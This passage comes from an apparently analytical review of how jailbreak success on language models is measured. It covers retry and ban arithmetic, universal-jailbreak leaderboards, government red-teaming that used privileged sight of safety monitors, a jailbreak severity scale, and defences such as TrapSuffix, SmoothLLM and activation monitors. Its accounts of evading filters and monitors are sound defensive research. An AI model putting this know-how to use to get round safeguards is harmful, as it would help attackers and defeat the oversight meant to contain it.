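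To fix this, the researcher can average the runs for each request and calculate the interval from the spread of those $n$ averages. She can also resample the requests with replacement, keeping all of each request's runs together, recalculate the success rate many times, and calculate the interval from the spread of the results. If she wants to describe only the requests she tested, she can use a narrower interval, because differences between requests no longer add uncertainty. But she can't use that interval to make claims about harmful requests in general.

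### What a report of reliability should state

Papers disagree about what needs reporting. Monteuuis and colleagues ask for the number of passes required during generation, the number of verdicts required during evaluation and the judge's temperature. They consider the target model's temperature and the attack seed secondary because they rarely changed the ranking of attacks. This seems wrong for a claim about reliability, because a shift of up to 18 points is large and their evaluation could not show the full effect of sampling if it judged the same answer repeatedly.

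A report of an attack's success rate should define success and say what the researcher repeated. Judging one answer ten times, sampling ten answers to one prompt, and running the whole search for a prompt ten times give three different success rates. The report should also list what stayed fixed, including the model version, system prompt, decoding settings and judge. If the attack kept only some of its prompts, the report should explain how it chose them and confirm that the final test used new attempts.

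Papers should report any-of-$N$ and all-of-$k$ success, for stated values of $N$ and $k$, alongside the average success rate on one attempt. Publishing the number of successes for each request is better still, because other researchers can then calculate the rates for any $N$ or $k$ up to the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving competing attacks the same number of answers, but add that this doesn't equalise the resources they use, since some attacks also use gradients or other models. When an attack has several configurations, Maple and colleagues propose publishing the result for each one, which is useful even where VSM is hard to interpret.

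Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand for judge errors with each new attack or defence. They also ask researchers to account for the judge's false positives when an attack makes many attempts.

A good summary can be as short as this invented example: "We tested one prompt for each of 200 requests and sampled 20 new answers to each prompt at temperature 1. The average success rate per attempt was 40%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 46% calculated across requests. At least one of ten attempts succeeded for 63% of requests, and all ten succeeded for 19%." The 19% is the most useful figure for judging control, and readers could not work it out if a paper reported only the 63%.

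## What reliability means for deployed models and their defenders

How reliable a jailbreak has to be depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs a single answer can resend a prompt until it works, so any-of-$N$ success measures that threat. Someone who needs help with a long task, or who shares a prompt with others, needs the jailbreak to work nearly every time.

### Single answers and long tasks

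Retrying mainly helps an attacker who can recognise a success. An expert can throw away refusals and wrong answers and keep the useful one. A novice who can't tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one gains much less from 50 attempts, and may need a reliable attack even for one question.

In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, which describes their tests and safeguards, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of defence than about repeated successes. It expects that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over several steps, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially.

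The number of attempts an unreliable jailbreak needs to complete a long task depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the attack works on each step 90% of the time. If every refusal forces the attacker to start again, only 0.5% of runs reach the end, and finishing the task takes about 1,900 attempts at individual steps on average. If the attacker can retry the failed step, it takes about 56. The number of attempts therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps only when a refusal destroys the progress made so far.

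OpenAI also measured sustained success directly. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without a redesign for each one, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of security tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0%. After OpenAI changed the safeguards further in response to this attack, it completed none. Because the changes were a response to this attack, that result is little evidence of how well the safeguards would block attacks OpenAI hasn't seen.

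### When retries have a cost

A refusal that sometimes fails is weak protection if the attacker can keep retrying, since even a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. A public tracker that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December shows how quickly this happens. One of its tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack on Nemotron had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only 17%.

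A provider can make retries costly by closing accounts. Let $d$ be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. An attacker with one account then gets an answer before losing it with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

The table uses a $d$ of 10%. In the last column, the attacker needs 50 separate successes and can retry each one until banned.

| Success probability per attempt | Gets one answer | Gets all 50 answers |
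|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 91% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 95% |

Without bans, all three attackers would eventually get everything they wanted. Monitoring stops most attempts with a weak prompt but hardly affects a very reliable prompt, which produces few failures for the provider to notice. Similarly, a cap of five attempts leaves a prompt with a $p$ of 1% about a 5% chance of success, but one with a $p$ of 50% about a 97% chance.

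The calculation leaves out attackers' ability to open new accounts and providers' ability to detect successful attempts, which have opposite effects. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, and its responses range from closer monitoring to a ban. Companies that build on its models can attach an identifier to each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole service. OpenAI admits that enforcement by account is imprecise and may also affect people doing legitimate security work. None of these measures affects someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

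Output filters lower $p$ itself. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block the answer. On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. If its cybersecurity misses were random, a jailbreak with a $p$ of 50% would deliver a harmful answer on about 10% of attempts.

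The misses are probably not random. In cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% of cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the generated text. If these two checks missed cases independently, together they would catch about 95%, far more than the overall 80.6%. Conversations that escape one check therefore seem to escape the other too. An attacker who finds such a conversation may be able to reuse it, but resending one that the filter catches may never work.

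### Universal jailbreaks in current models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard*, published that July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

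Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of these were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72 requests in the domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
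|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key. Like other attack success rates, the 75% threshold measures how many requests the jailbreak works on, not how often it works when the same request is repeated. A jailbreak with a $p$ of 80% on every request would usually meet the threshold, but it would complete a ten-step task without retries only 11% of the time.

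The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist low-effort, common attacks, but much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. If the random attacks were representative of these combinations, 1,000 failures would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.3% are universal jailbreaks, so about 300,000 could still exist. The expert-guided attacks reduce this uncertainty somewhat, but the tester did not tailor them to any one model.

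Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target model's replies, including GCG. They say these methods are particularly effective against the most robust models but too resource-intensive for a test of this size.

The automatic judge could also have undercounted successes. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to average a measured 75%. The real effect is probably smaller, because strong jailbreaks tend to produce answers that are easier to judge. In biology, the judge missed about a third of true jailbreaks, which would put even a perfect attack below the 75% threshold on average. The expert-guided attacks still produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

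By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol up to its launch, according to OpenAI's system card. It often found them within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to preserve the model's abilities.

Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they could see immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. This feedback lets a tester improve an attack step by step instead of guessing why it failed. OpenAI tried to reproduce and patch each reported jailbreak before launch, and FAR.AI tested the model afterwards with fixed attacks. The two results are therefore compatible. The institute still expects further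 testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Six hours is still a long time by past standards. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes an earlier report in which the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The longer search doesn't make a jailbreak less reliable once it has been found.

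### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Even a jailbreak that isn't universal can have serious consequences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Developers had no common scale for deciding how urgently to respond to such a report. Anthropic drafted one with outside partners when it brought the model back. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

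Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four dimensions, each with a score from 0 to 3.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No help beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target only | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without a redesign |
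| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two dimensions measure likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to reach a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, since it sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. For example, a jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic offers nothing beyond services already sold on the black market, so it cannot rate highly however easy it is to use. The baseline rises as freely available tools improve, so the same jailbreak may score lower in two years. The Forum set 21 December as the deadline for comments and advises against relying on the framework before then.

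None of the four dimensions measures repeatability. Kumari describes one as how easily others can find and reproduce a technique, but this seems to mean obtaining the technique rather than getting the same result each time. Repeatability may still affect the score indirectly. If a jailbreak fails half the time, its user has to notice each failure and retry, which should lower its ease of deployment. Frequent refusals during a long task would also reduce the capability gain. But two evaluators could easily score the same unreliable jailbreak differently. Asking for a success rate over a stated number of fresh attempts would remove much of that ambiguity.

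The scale also separates how powerful a jailbreak is from how hard it is to find. The institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol might score high for gain and scope but low for discovery, because its testers had privileged access. The discovery score could rise quickly if someone published the prompts.

### Steering the search into a trap

Most defences try to recognise an attack when it arrives. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, instead train the model so that a search for an adversarial suffix tends to end in an outcome the defender has chosen. The search should return either a suffix that doesn't work or one that contains a recognisable fingerprint.

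The defender picks 100 trap tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text. For each harmful training request, the defender generates a random suffix $u$ and makes a copy, $u'$, in which trap tokens replace some of the original tokens. Training then adjusts a small set of additional weights, using four terms that act on the attacker's search and a fifth that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

One term makes the trap attractive. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the attacker's loss on the target opening, it is

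$$\max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}(u') - \mathcal{L}(u) + \gamma\right)$$

The term is zero only when the trap suffix has a loss at least $\gamma$ below that of the ordinary suffix. A search that compares the two will then keep the trap. Another term raises $\mathcal{L}(u')$, so that a trap suffix has a lower loss than its neighbours, but one still too high to jailbreak the model.

These two aims are compatible. Both terms have the same weight, so until the trap is ahead by $\gamma$, their effects on $\mathcal{L}(u')$ cancel and training only raises $\mathcal{L}(u)$. Once it is, training raises $\mathcal{L}(u')$ instead. The loss rises for both kinds of suffix but stays slightly lower for the trap.

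The third term uses the gradients to push trap tokens towards the top of GCG's list of promising swaps. The fourth teaches the model to answer trap suffixes with harmless text that isn't a refusal, which exploits attacks that stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear. With AutoDAN, 96% to 100% of the apparent successes on the defended models were harmless answers.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, with 100 requests per model. The table adds up the results from the three models, so each figure is out of 300 attempts.

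| Attack | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, TrapSuffix | Harmful and untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| Probe sampling, a faster GCG | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated annealing | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Transfer attack | 208 | 91 | 0 |

The abstract reports an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the detailed results give 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. They also count a jailbreak as defended if its suffix contains a trap token. Counting every harmful answer, the success rate fell from 53% to about 8%, which is still a large improvement. Whether the traced answers do any harm depends on what the operator does with the trace. Checking for trap tokens takes a fraction of a millisecond, so the operator could do it before the model answers and block the prompt.

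Most of the remaining harmful answers came from the transfer attack, which, like Yang and colleagues' method, removes unnecessary constraints from the search objective. It still succeeded on 30% of attempts. All 91 of its successful suffixes contained trap tokens, so against this attack TrapSuffix mainly marked prompts.

Marking also has drawbacks. Du and colleagues flag any prompt with at least one trap token, a threshold they set from the 80th percentile of scores on ordinary text. By itself, that rule allows false alarms on up to a fifth of ordinary prompts. The defended models also scored 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

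An attacker who knows the trap tokens can exclude them from the search. When Du and colleagues did this with GCG on Qwen, the attack failed on all 25 requests, even with up to 4,000 search steps. However, GCG succeeded on only four of 25 requests without any defence, and 25 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. The transfer attack would have been a harder test, and if it worked without trap tokens, its suffixes would leave no fingerprint.

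It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the traps. GCG still failed on all 25 requests when any one or two of the four terms were removed, even though far fewer suffixes then contained trap tokens. Perhaps almost any additional training on these requests would disrupt GCG. Testing a model trained on the same data without any of the four terms would help settle this.

The defence may even help attackers target other models. Suffixes that the transfer attack found on the undefended Qwen model worked on 25% of requests to another open model, Yi 1.5, while those found on the defended Qwen worked on 51%. The suffixes from the defended model contained trap tokens, but the other model's operator would need to know which tokens to look for.

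### Randomised inputs and recovery training

A defender can also exploit the fragility of adversarial suffixes by changing the prompt at random. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, alters some characters in each copy, and combines the model's responses. If a suffix depends on its exact characters, the attack should fail on most of the altered copies. In Du and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM cut GCG's average success rate from 35% to 4%, but AutoDAN's only from 46% to 38%.

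The main objection is that fluent prompts survive small changes, as these figures suggest. SmoothLLM also added an average delay of 39 seconds, which would be too slow for most chatbots. If the service draws new random changes each time, an attacker can resend the same prompt until one version works. Best-of-$N$ jailbreaking succeeds by making this kind of random edit, so randomness helps the defender only when retries are limited.

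Separate filters did better in the same comparison. WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful, reduced the average success rate to 1% or less, with a delay of about two seconds. It needed 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 megabytes for TrapSuffix. For an operator with enough memory to run WildGuard, TrapSuffix offers little extra protection against these five attacks. Du and colleagues suggest using TrapSuffix alongside filters.

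Recovery training weakens attacks that use the prefix objective, because it teaches the model to return to a refusal even after an affirmative opening. Rare failures still remain. In experiments by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, GCG seldom succeeded against the recovery-trained Llama 2 when they sampled one answer per request, but it succeeded on about half of the requests when they sampled 50 and counted any harmful answer as a success. Attackers can also search for openings that the training did not cover, as AdvPrefix does.

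OpenAI's newest safeguard acts at the same point but is separate from the model's training. On GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations as it generates an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. An attacker therefore has to get the whole answer past the monitor, even if the model starts by complying. The UK institute's testers, who could see the monitor's reasoning, still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol.
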